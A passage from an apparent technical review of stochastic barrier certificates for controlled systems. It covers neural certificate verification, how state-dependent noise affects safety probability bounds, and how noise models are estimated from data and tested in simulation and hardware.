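Q is at most 2,722.5 on the initial states. It is at least 5,248 on the strip and at least 4,100 on the edge of the domain, which the paper's definition also counts as unsafe. The generator of Q⁸, a polynomial of degree 16, is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − (2,722.5/4,100)⁸, or 96 per cent. The generator of Q¹⁸ is negative too, which raises the bound to more than 99.9 per cent.

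The sign of the generator takes a few lines to check. For Q^m it equals mQ^(m−2) times

−Q(3.56x₁² + 0.8x₁x₂ + 0.88x₂²) + 0.02(m − 1)[x₁²(2x₁ + 0.6x₂)² + x₂²(0.6x₁ + x₂)²].

With m = 18, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = t, this is −(2.2 + 2.12t + 2.895t² + 0.52t³ + 0.1t⁴), which is negative for every t. Scaling x only multiplies the expression by a positive number, and on the line x₁ = 0 it is −0.1x₂⁴.

The experimenters set the 95 per cent threshold in the table in advance, so it isn't evidence that neural certificates can do no better, but it also means the two-dimensional experiment can't show an advantage over polynomials. The experiment tests the checking algorithm, and the fall from 92,911 cells to 607 is a real improvement in that algorithm.

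Extra dimensions don't make the noise harder to handle. The generator applied to |x|² gives −2.96|x|² in every dimension, and |x|^q works for the same powers. In n dimensions the unsafe region is a block in which every coordinate but the second lies between −100 and −80, so its share of the domain shrinks from a tenth in two dimensions to one ten-thousandth in five and one billionth in ten. In five dimensions the block's nearest point is 160 from the origin, while the farthest initial state is only 125 away. The hand-written score |x|⁷⁵ therefore bounds the chance of entering the block by about one in 90 million. It doesn't adequately bound the chance of leaving the domain, a separate requirement that probably accounts for most of the remaining difficulty.

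Increasing the noise coefficient σ is enough to make a benchmark harder. With noise of strength σ|x_i| on each coordinate, the highest usable power of |x| is just below 1 + 3/σ².

| σ | Limit on the power | Proved probability in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 31% |
| 1 | 4 | 11% |

Better-shaped certificates would improve all three rows, but the trend shows where the benchmark would start to distinguish good methods from poor ones.

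Treating the noise as state-dependent matters here, even though the noise is weak. The largest noise in the safe set is 20 in each coordinate, but near the target, at a distance of 25, it is at most 5. If a verifier assumed a noise of 20 everywhere, the highest usable power would fall from 76 to about 4.7, and the proved probability from 88 to 12 per cent.

In Xue's one-dimensional example, the noise offsets a quarter of the drift's effect on x². From the worst initial state, the exact success probability is 0.4095, and the certificate proves a lower bound of 0.408. That bound depends on a setting α, which discounts paths that take a long time to reach the target. A polynomial of degree 8 is enough to prove 0.408 with α = 0.001, but with α = 0.1 even degree 14 can't prove 0.35. The example has no controller or neural network. Nobody seems to have run a neural method on it, though the known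 answer would show directly how far the method's bound falls below the exact probability.

### What sampling leaves unproved in ten dimensions

Above five dimensions, *Training with Hard Constraints* uses sampled states instead of cells. It trains a certificate network in the ordinary way, freezes all but the last layer, and chooses that layer's weights by linear programming so that the conditions hold at every sampled state. For the ten-dimensional system, the paper reports a probability of 0.999994 with a million samples, after 94 seconds on one processor thread.

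The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that a fresh state drawn from the sampling distribution violates the certificate conditions with probability at most 0.00013. The figure of 0.999994 is a lower bound on the probability of success only if the conditions also hold in the leftover region, as the paper states. Subtracting 0.00013 from it would not repair the claim, because 0.00013 applies to randomly drawn states and not to the states the system visits. The system might cross the leftover region on every run.

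The leftover region can also be much wider than its probability suggests. The method draws 70 per cent of its samples evenly from outside the initial, target and unsafe sets. In a two-dimensional domain 200 wide, a violating square could go undetected only if it were less than about 2.5 wide. In ten dimensions, an undetected cube could be 85 wide, while the target is only 50 wide. Lowering that limit to 25 would take about 200 billion samples. The number of samples needed for a given width grows exponentially with the dimension, even though the number needed for a given probability doesn't depend on it.

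A small region that violates the certificate conditions is more dangerous when the noise vanishes inside it. In the joint-training task, for example, the origin lies outside the target. If a controller gave no command at the origin and pulled nearby states in, paths could settle there and never reach the target, whereas constant noise would eventually push them out. The violating region might be tiny and easily missed by random samples, but it could still hold a large share of the paths.

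In every case study, the pre-trained certificate violated a condition at one or more of the sampled states until the linear program adjusted its last layer. A low training loss therefore did not reliably indicate that the conditions held across a large random sample, let alone everywhere.

### Constant noise in the pendulum and the Lorenz system

The pendulum has a neural network controller with three hidden layers of 64 units. It starts near the bottom and has to swing up to within 90 degrees of upright, at a speed of at most 4 radians per second. The noise acts on the angular velocity with a constant strength of 2.

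The motor easily overpowers this noise. With the paper's values for mass, length and maximum torque, full torque accelerates the pendulum at 160 rad/s², about eight times the largest acceleration from gravity. In a tenth of a second, the motor can change the speed by 16 rad/s, while the change from noise has a standard deviation of 0.63 rad/s. A torque error of a few per cent would be a more natural source of noise for such a machine. It would be largest during the swing and fade near the upright position, but neither paper tests it.

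With constant noise, the pendulum can't meet the requirement in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* that it stay in its target forever, but it could stay for a long time. If friction alone damped the motion, the speed would have a standard deviation of 0.87 rad/s, and the limit of 4 rad/s would be 4.6 standard deviations away. A guarantee that the pendulum stays for a fixed time would be true and useful. The later comparison in *Training with Hard Constraints* doesn't test this, because that paper removed the requirement to stay from the older code before running it. Its pendulum results concern reaching the target safely, which constant noise doesn't prevent.

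The controller for the three-dimensional Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, is linear and was trained together with the certificate in about four hours. The paper writes the noise as a column of three entries, each 0.1, multiplied by a single dw. Read literally, this means one random source drives all three states at once, so the generator needs the certificate's mixed second derivatives as well as the pure ones.

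The general formula in *Training with Hard Constraints* includes the mixed second derivatives, but the appendix on computing the generator for a neural network gives only the pure ones. If the program also omits the mixed derivatives, its certificate is valid for three independent noise sources but not necessarily for one shared source. For a convex certificate, the full noise term can be up to three times the sum of the pure terms. The function (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² reaches that limit, with a full noise term of 0.09 and a sum of pure terms of 0.03.

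With noise this weak, the missing terms may well be smaller than the margin by which the certificate passes, but a proof still has to include them.

### A tilt-rotor aircraft with constant noise

The most realistic system in *Training with Hard Constraints* is NASA's XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt forward to change from hovering to ordinary flight. The model has three states: airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. A neural network with 64 hidden units sets the thrust, the angle of attack and the rate of tilt. The aircraft starts at an airspeed of about 30 (presumably metres per second) with its rotors at about 60 degrees, and has to reach an airspeed of 65 to 85 with its rotors at 25 to 35 degrees. Joint training took almost 23 hours and used 167,411 cells to prove a 95 per cent probability of success, and every simulated flight succeeded.

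The noise on the airspeed has a constant strength of 0.5 over a domain that runs from an airspeed of 0.5 to 100. This is hard to reconcile with the physics of drag, where the effect of a gust grows with airspeed. If the noise strength grew in proportion to airspeed, the variance would be eight times as large at 85 as at 30.

Without correction, the constant noise would give the airspeed a standard deviation of 2 over 16 seconds. Proportional noise that matched it at an airspeed of 30 would give about 5.7 at an airspeed of 85 over the same time. The target is only 20 wide, so the increase could matter. The controller does correct the airspeed, and it may have enough spare thrust to keep the guarantee. But the certificate covers only the constant model, and the published figures don't show how much extra noise it would tolerate.

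Constant noise is easier to justify for the flight-path angle. A vertical gust w changes the angle of attack by about w/v at airspeed v. Lift grows with v², so the gust changes the lift by an amount proportional to vw. The equation for the flight-path angle divides lift by v, which leaves a disturbance proportional to w alone. This holds when the wings carry the aircraft, and less well near hover, where the rotors provide most of the lift.

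Errors in thrust would be harder to include. Thrust appears in the equations for both airspeed v and flight-path angle, so an error in thrust per unit mass would be multiplied by cos(α + β) in the first and by sin(α + β)/v in the second, where α is the angle of attack and β is the rotor tilt. The size of the noise would depend on the commanded thrust, its direction would change as the rotors tilt, and its effect on the flight-path angle would grow as the aircraft slows. The method would then need a noise matrix that depends on the command, as well as the mixed second derivatives of the barrier function.

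### What noise the software accepts

In discrete time, the choice of software often determines the noise model. StochasticBarrier.jl, a toolbox by Mazouz and colleagues, accepts only additive noise, specified by one standard deviation per state. They test it in more than 30 case studies, each over ten steps, on eight kinds of system with one to six dimensions, including a pendulum modeled by a neural network.

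The comparisons with other software are also restricted to additive noise, so they measure speed and tightness but do not show which approach would best handle noise that varies. PRoTECT, a Python tool for linear and polynomial systems, is between 5 and 1,000 times slower in these tests and often returns a vacuous bound on the more complex ones. A MATLAB program from the work of Santoyo and colleagues accepts only linear systems in discrete time.

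One kind of multiplicative noise does fit the toolbox after a change of variable. Suppose the state is positive and x⁺ = f(x)·exp(sw), where w is a standard normal variable. With y = log x, this becomes

y⁺ = log f(e^y) + sw,

which has additive Gaussian noise. If f contains a neural network, the user can supply linear bounds on log f(e^y) in each cell, a form the toolbox already accepts. A geometric Brownian motion observed at regular intervals is a special case with a linear f. But the toolbox treats everything outside the chosen region as unsafe, and a state that approaches zero moves off towards minus infinity in y. The lower limit therefore has to be far enough down that the system is unlikely to reach it within the time horizon. With s = 0.1, ten steps of noise spread y by only about 0.32, so this costs little. The noise in (0.9 + 0.3w)x doesn't fit, because its logarithm isn't Gaussian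 and the multiplier can be negative.

StocHy, AMYTISS and IMPaCT compute probabilities on a finite grid model instead of searching for a barrier. In principle, this method can handle any noise for which the program can compute or bound the probability of moving between cells. For a system with few state variables, it may be a more direct way to handle multiplicative noise than extending a barrier tool, but the grid grows exponentially with the dimension.

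In principle, neural certificates in discrete time allow more general noise. The definition by Badings and colleagues lets bounded noise enter the dynamics in any way, and their method verifies probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent. However, the definition also requires the next state to lie inside a bounded domain for every noise value. With the multiplier 0.9 + 0.3w and w cut off at ±4, a state at the edge of the domain could land 2.1 times as far from the origin. A benchmark with this noise would have to move states that land outside the domain back to its edge and count the edge as unsafe. This small change keeps the proof valid because any path that leaves the domain then counts as a failure.

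## Simulation, hardware and data: estimating how noise varies with the state

Every guarantee so far assumes that the designer knows σ(x, u), the size of the noise at each state and command. For a real machine, the designer has to estimate this function from physics, measurements or both, and the estimate will never be exactly right. The effect of an error on the guarantee depends largely on where in the safe set the error occurs.

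### How an error in the noise model changes the guarantee

If the barrier is B(x) = x²/R² and the true variance at x exceeds the estimate by δ, the expected value of B at the next step is higher by δ/R². Since β must be at least the largest expected growth in the safe set, it rises by at most δ/R², and the proved safety probability over N steps falls by at most Nδ/R². If the expected-growth condition already had slack of at least δ/R² at x, the guarantee doesn't change.

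In the earlier system x⁺ = 0.9x + σ(x)w, with R = 10 and an estimated variance of 0.01 + 0.09x², β is 0.0001 and the proved safety probability over 100 steps is 0.99. The same β is valid for any zero-mean noise whose variance is at most 0.01 + 0.19x².

| State x | Estimated variance | Largest variance that leaves β unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 4.76 |
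| 10 | 9.01 | 19.01 |

At the edge of the safe set, the true variance can be twice the estimate without weakening the guarantee, but at the origin an error of only 0.01 doubles β and lowers the guarantee to 0.98. The designer therefore needs only an upper bound on the variance that is tight where the condition barely holds. This is enough for a quadratic barrier, but a barrier such as x⁴ also requires a bound on the fourth moment.

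Errors in the mean can weaken the guarantee more. If the noise has an unmodelled mean of 0.1 at every state, the guarantee in this example falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and a mean of 0.5 makes it vacuous.

### Three ways to estimate σ

The first is a physical formula with fitted constants. With the drag formula, the designer only has to estimate the drag coefficient and the strength of the gusts from data. In the one-dimensional example, the designer would compute the residual x⁺ − 0.9x at each logged step and fit a straight line to its square as a function of x². The intercept estimates the constant part of the variance, and the slope the multiplicative part. A short log may be enough because there are only two unknowns, but the result will be inaccurate if the formula is.

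Regression with input-dependent variance trains a neural network to estimate how the noise variance depends on the state x and control input u. For each logged residual r, the network outputs a variance v(x, u), and training minimizes the average of ½(r²/v + ln v). The first term penalizes variances that are too small, and the second penalizes variances that are too large. The expected loss is lowest when v equals the true variance.

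In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of regression with physics, using data from a full-sized off-road vehicle. Their network uses the vehicle's state, the commands, terrain readings and the predicted forces to predict the noise. Part of its output is independent noise in quantities such as the tyre forces, which the equations of motion convert into correlated noise in position, heading and speed. The rest is an unconstrained correction to the noise matrix. Models with more of this physical structure performed better than models without it.

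Gibson and colleagues observe that uncertainty tends to rise with speed. A certificate would need an upper limit on the variance at each speed. Their model can't supply this limit outside its training data, because it caps each variance at a fitted ceiling, whereas multiplicative noise keeps growing. Their method also uses hand-tuned gains to shrink the predicted uncertainty during driving, which they describe as a heuristic to account for the controller's future corrections. A barrier certificate wouldn't need this adjustment, because the expected-growth condition uses only the noise of a single step and already includes the controller.

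The third option is a generative model, which learns the whole distribution of the disturbance at each state. *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues, 2023) uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that takes the state and a random hidden variable and returns a mean and a covariance. Combining these outputs over many values of the hidden variable gives the overall mean and covariance at that state. In a simulated test with three minutes of data, the average error in the covariance was 0.095, while the true variances lay between 0.5 and 1.5. A diffusion model was slightly less accurate and nearly a hundred times slower.

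An average error of this size is good for control, but it doesn't bound the error at any particular state. The method also assumes that the disturbance doesn't depend on the command. If it does, the model learns an average over the commands in the training flights, and a new controller that gives larger commands in the same state will produce more noise than the model predicts.

### Few measurements where the noise is largest

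A good controller keeps the machine away from the edge of the safe set, so the logs contain little data from there. In the example, the long-run average of x² is 0.1, so |x| can exceed 9 in at most about one logged step in 800. These rare states also have little influence on training. If a network predicts a quarter of the true variance in all of them, the average training loss rises by only about 0.001.

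A rough estimate at the edge can be enough. Multiplying the estimated variance by the factor in the next table gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, assuming independent Gaussian residuals from states with nearly the same variance.

| Number of residuals | Factor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 |

In the example, the variance at the edge can be 2.1 times the estimate, so 16 residuals would be enough. Heavy-tailed noise requires more, as does checking many regions at once, because each region adds a chance of error.

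Extrapolating from the middle of the safe set is riskier. Suppose a small extra term, 0.002x⁴, makes the true variance 0.01 + 0.09x² + 0.002x⁴. At |x| = 1, this term raises the variance by 2 per cent, which is no more than the standard error from 5,000 residuals. At the edge of the safe set, it more than triples the variance, from 9.01 to 29.01. The required β is then 0.1, which makes the bound vacuous after ten steps.

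Designers can collect some of the missing data safely. If the noise depends on speed and the danger comes from obstacles, a vehicle can record high-speed residuals in an open field. This doesn't work for the turbulence a drone's rotors create near the ground, because the drone has to fly there to measure it. In simulation, the designer can start the machine at the edge of the safe region.

### Comparisons with fixed noise models

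Cosner and colleagues tested their learned model on a simulated quadrotor with this kind of ground effect. The noise variance was 51 times as large at ground level as one metre up, and nearly all the increase occurred in the last half metre. They trained the model on 20 simulated descents to the ground. Their safety filter predicted the next safety margin from the learned mean and subtracted an allowance proportional to the learned variance.

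Over 100 simulated flights per controller, this filter behaved much like one that used the true noise. It was less conservative than a filter with a single mean and covariance for all the training data, and more robust than filters that ignored the variance. A single covariance can be too large in some states and too small in others. For example, if a fifth of the training data came from ground level and the rest from higher up, the pooled variance would be 11 times too large in the air and only about a fifth of the true value at the ground.

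The proved safety bound was much weaker than the actual performance. The theorem allows the expected margin to shrink to 0.9975 times its value at each step, and two seconds of flight take 666 steps, so even from the safest possible start it can't prove a safety probability above 0.19 for that period. Cosner and colleagues attribute part of the looseness to long stretches of flight with little noise, which the bound doesn't account for.

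They also flew a real quadrotor, after collecting about two minutes of training data from a human pilot for each experiment. In the first experiment, the drone dropped from about two metres, at least 50 times with each controller. Every controller kept it safe except the one with no correction for model error. The noise was small, so a network that predicted only the mean did as well as the full model.

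In the second experiment, the drone carried a 0.55-kilogram load on a cable, which neither the drone's model nor its measured state included. The full model had no safety violations, while the mean-only network had several failures. This shows that modelling the variance helps, but not whether letting it depend on the state does, because the experiment didn't include a controller with a fixed covariance. The supermartingale proof doesn't cover this flight because the swinging load makes the disturbance depend on the past. As with correlated gusts, the remedy is to add the missing variables to the state, in this case the load's angle and speed.

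*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining predictions with sensor measurements. One version assumes fixed noise with zero mean. The other assumes a measurement of (1 + p)x + v, where p and v are random, so part of the error grows with x. A controller then keeps the estimated state far enough from the boundary to limit the risk of crossing it.

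In the first simulation, a one-dimensional system had to get as close as possible to a target at 6 without passing 5. Neither filter let the true position cross the boundary in 100 runs, but the state-dependent filter got to 4.96, while the fixed one stopped at 4.64. In the second, a wheeled vehicle followed a wavy path. The average tracking error was 0.34 with the state-dependent filter and 3.57 with the fixed one, and about 14 per cent of the fixed filter's runs failed.

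Most of this difference probably comes from the mean of the noise rather than its varying size. In both simulations p has a mean of 0.1, so the sensor reads about 10 per cent too high, and the fixed filter does not correct for this. At x = 5 in the first simulation, the bias is about 0.51 and the random error only about 0.005. A system that relied on the biased reading would stop near 4.54, close to the observed 4.64. A fairer baseline would correct the bias and keep the fixed variance. Walia and colleagues took a measurement only once every ten seconds to make the effect easier to see, and they left hardware tests to future work.

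### Certificates built from noise samples

Some methods build a certificate directly from samples, without a noise model. The noise distribution can be unknown, but these methods assume that it is the same in every state. They differ in which quantity must have this common distribution.

*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) makes the strictest version of the assumption. Its system is x⁺ = f(x) + η, where the noise η has the same unknown distribution in every state, so each logged step gives x⁺ − f(x) as a sample of η. One of the test systems is a vehicle in wind, where drag would make the real noise depend on speed.

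If the noise depends on the state, pooling these samples can produce a false guarantee. In the example, the residuals have an average variance of 0.019 over a long log, so at most about 0.5 per cent are larger than 1.9. From x = 9, the system moves to 8.1 on average, and a push of more than 1.9 takes it out of the safe set. The pooled samples therefore give an upper bound of about 0.5 per cent on the risk of failure in the next step, but the true risk is 24 per cent. A longer log doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the estimate of the average variance more precise. The stated confidence is also wrong, because it assumes independent samples, and large residuals tend to follow one another when the noise depends on the state.

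Some certificates from pooled data are valid. With B = x²/100, the pooled variance gives β = 0.00019 and a bound of 0.98 on the safety probability over 100 steps. This bound holds because the true noise requires only β = 0.0001. But the pooled data alone don't show whether a particular certificate is valid.

The usual remedy is to model how the noise enters. If σ(x) is known, dividing each residual by it recovers w, which can have the same distribution in every state even though the noise term σ(x)w doesn't. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) allows any known continuous function f(x, d) and requires only the underlying disturbance d to have a single distribution. Its "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee means that, with a chosen confidence over the random samples, such as 99.9 per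 cent, the true safety probability is at least the stated value.

Their first method looks for a region that the system doesn't leave in one step under any of the sampled disturbances. For a barrier with m adjustable coefficients, it needs

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability of staying in the region for k steps is then at least (1 − ε)^k. A degree-4 polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require about 4,400 samples. This proves a safety probability of 0.95 for five steps but only 0.37 for 100. Proving 0.99 for 100 steps would take about 440,000 samples.

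One of the test systems has multiplicative noise, with x⁺ = x + 0.1(y + xd). A worst-case method that knows the exact range of d certifies 45 per cent of the safe set, while the sampling method with ε = 0.01 certifies 65 per cent, but only for a limited number of steps. Both figures come from simulated samples of d. On a real machine, the designer would have to calculate d from the measured motion, which involves dividing by 0.1x. At x = 0.01, a measurement error of 0.001 becomes an error of 1 in d, whose magnitude never exceeds 0.6. Data from near the origin, which are the most plentiful, are therefore the least useful. The designer can discard them without biasing the sample because d is independent of the current state.

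The second method of Wu and colleagues replaces the expected next score with an average over the samples plus a safety margin. The result is closer to an ordinary stochastic barrier certificate, but its guarantee covers only one step. The confidence applies to each state separately, and a path visits many states. The method also needs far more data. With the settings for the multiplicative example, the formula requires more than 20 million samples, or over two days of recording at 100 samples per second. The margin of 0.01 raises the allowance β from 0.0007 to 0.0107, so the bound would be vacuous at 100 steps even if the guarantee extended that far.

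*Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a grid model instead of a barrier. The disturbance w can enter the known dynamics f(x, u, w) nonlinearly but must have the same distribution in every state. For each pair of cells, the algorithm computes the fraction of samples that could carry the system from the first to the second and the fraction that certainly would. These fractions, with a margin for sampling error, bound the transition probability. For a joint confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ over a million such probabilities, the margin is 0.042 with 10,000 samples and 0.0042 with a million samples. Small margins add up over many cells, so the algorithm also bounds the probability of reaching whole groups of cells.

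In a test on a pendulum subject to wind drag, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the success probability is 0.55 with 5,000 samples and 0.007 with 10,000. The group's earlier method, in *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024), used a million samples on the same problem and reduced the gap to zero.

For a two-dimensional system with multiplicative noise, more data helps much less. Using a hundred times as many samples reduces the gap only from 0.37 to 0.26, which suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from the grid. The third test system, a model of four heated rooms, also has multiplicative noise and reaches a gap of 0.02. But its safe temperatures run from 18.5 to 23.5 degrees, so the standard deviation varies by only about 27 per cent and the noise is almost additive.

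Data collected during operation can also update a guarantee without improving the noise model. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) revises the safety probability whenever a sensor shows which region the system is in. The noise can enter in any way, but its distribution must be known in advance. If σ is wrong, the revised probability can be wrong too.

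### Testing a probability bound

A simulation that uses the certificate's noise model can reveal an error in the proof or the software. If a certificate guarantees a safety probability of 0.95, 11 failures in 100 runs would be strong evidence against it, since that many would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. Simulation also shows how loose a bound is. But it can't reveal an error in σ, because the simulator and the certificate use the same σ. Repeating the runs with σ increased for high-speed states does show how much error the controller can tolerate.

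Hardware trials include every source of noise, known or not, but researchers rarely run enough of them to confirm a high probability of safety. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure probability could be as high as 19 per cent after 14 trials without a failure, and 6 per cent after 50. Confirming a safety probability of 0.99 takes 299 trials without a failure, and 0.9999 takes about 30,000. The result also applies only to the starting states and weather in the trials, whereas a certificate covers every initial state in its model.

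Logged data can test the noise model, since every step provides a residual. The residuals divided by the predicted σ(x, u) should have a variance of 1 at every speed and command. If the variance is 1.5 at high speed, the model is wrong there, even if the average over the whole log is 1. Successive residuals should also be uncorrelated, and a correlation can indicate that the model is missing a state, such as the swing of a hanging load. A log can't test the model at states and commands that the machine never reached, and a retrained controller may reach them. An estimate of σ that includes the command can still be used with the new controller where the old data overlap with its behaviour, while an estimate based on the state alone may have to be redone.
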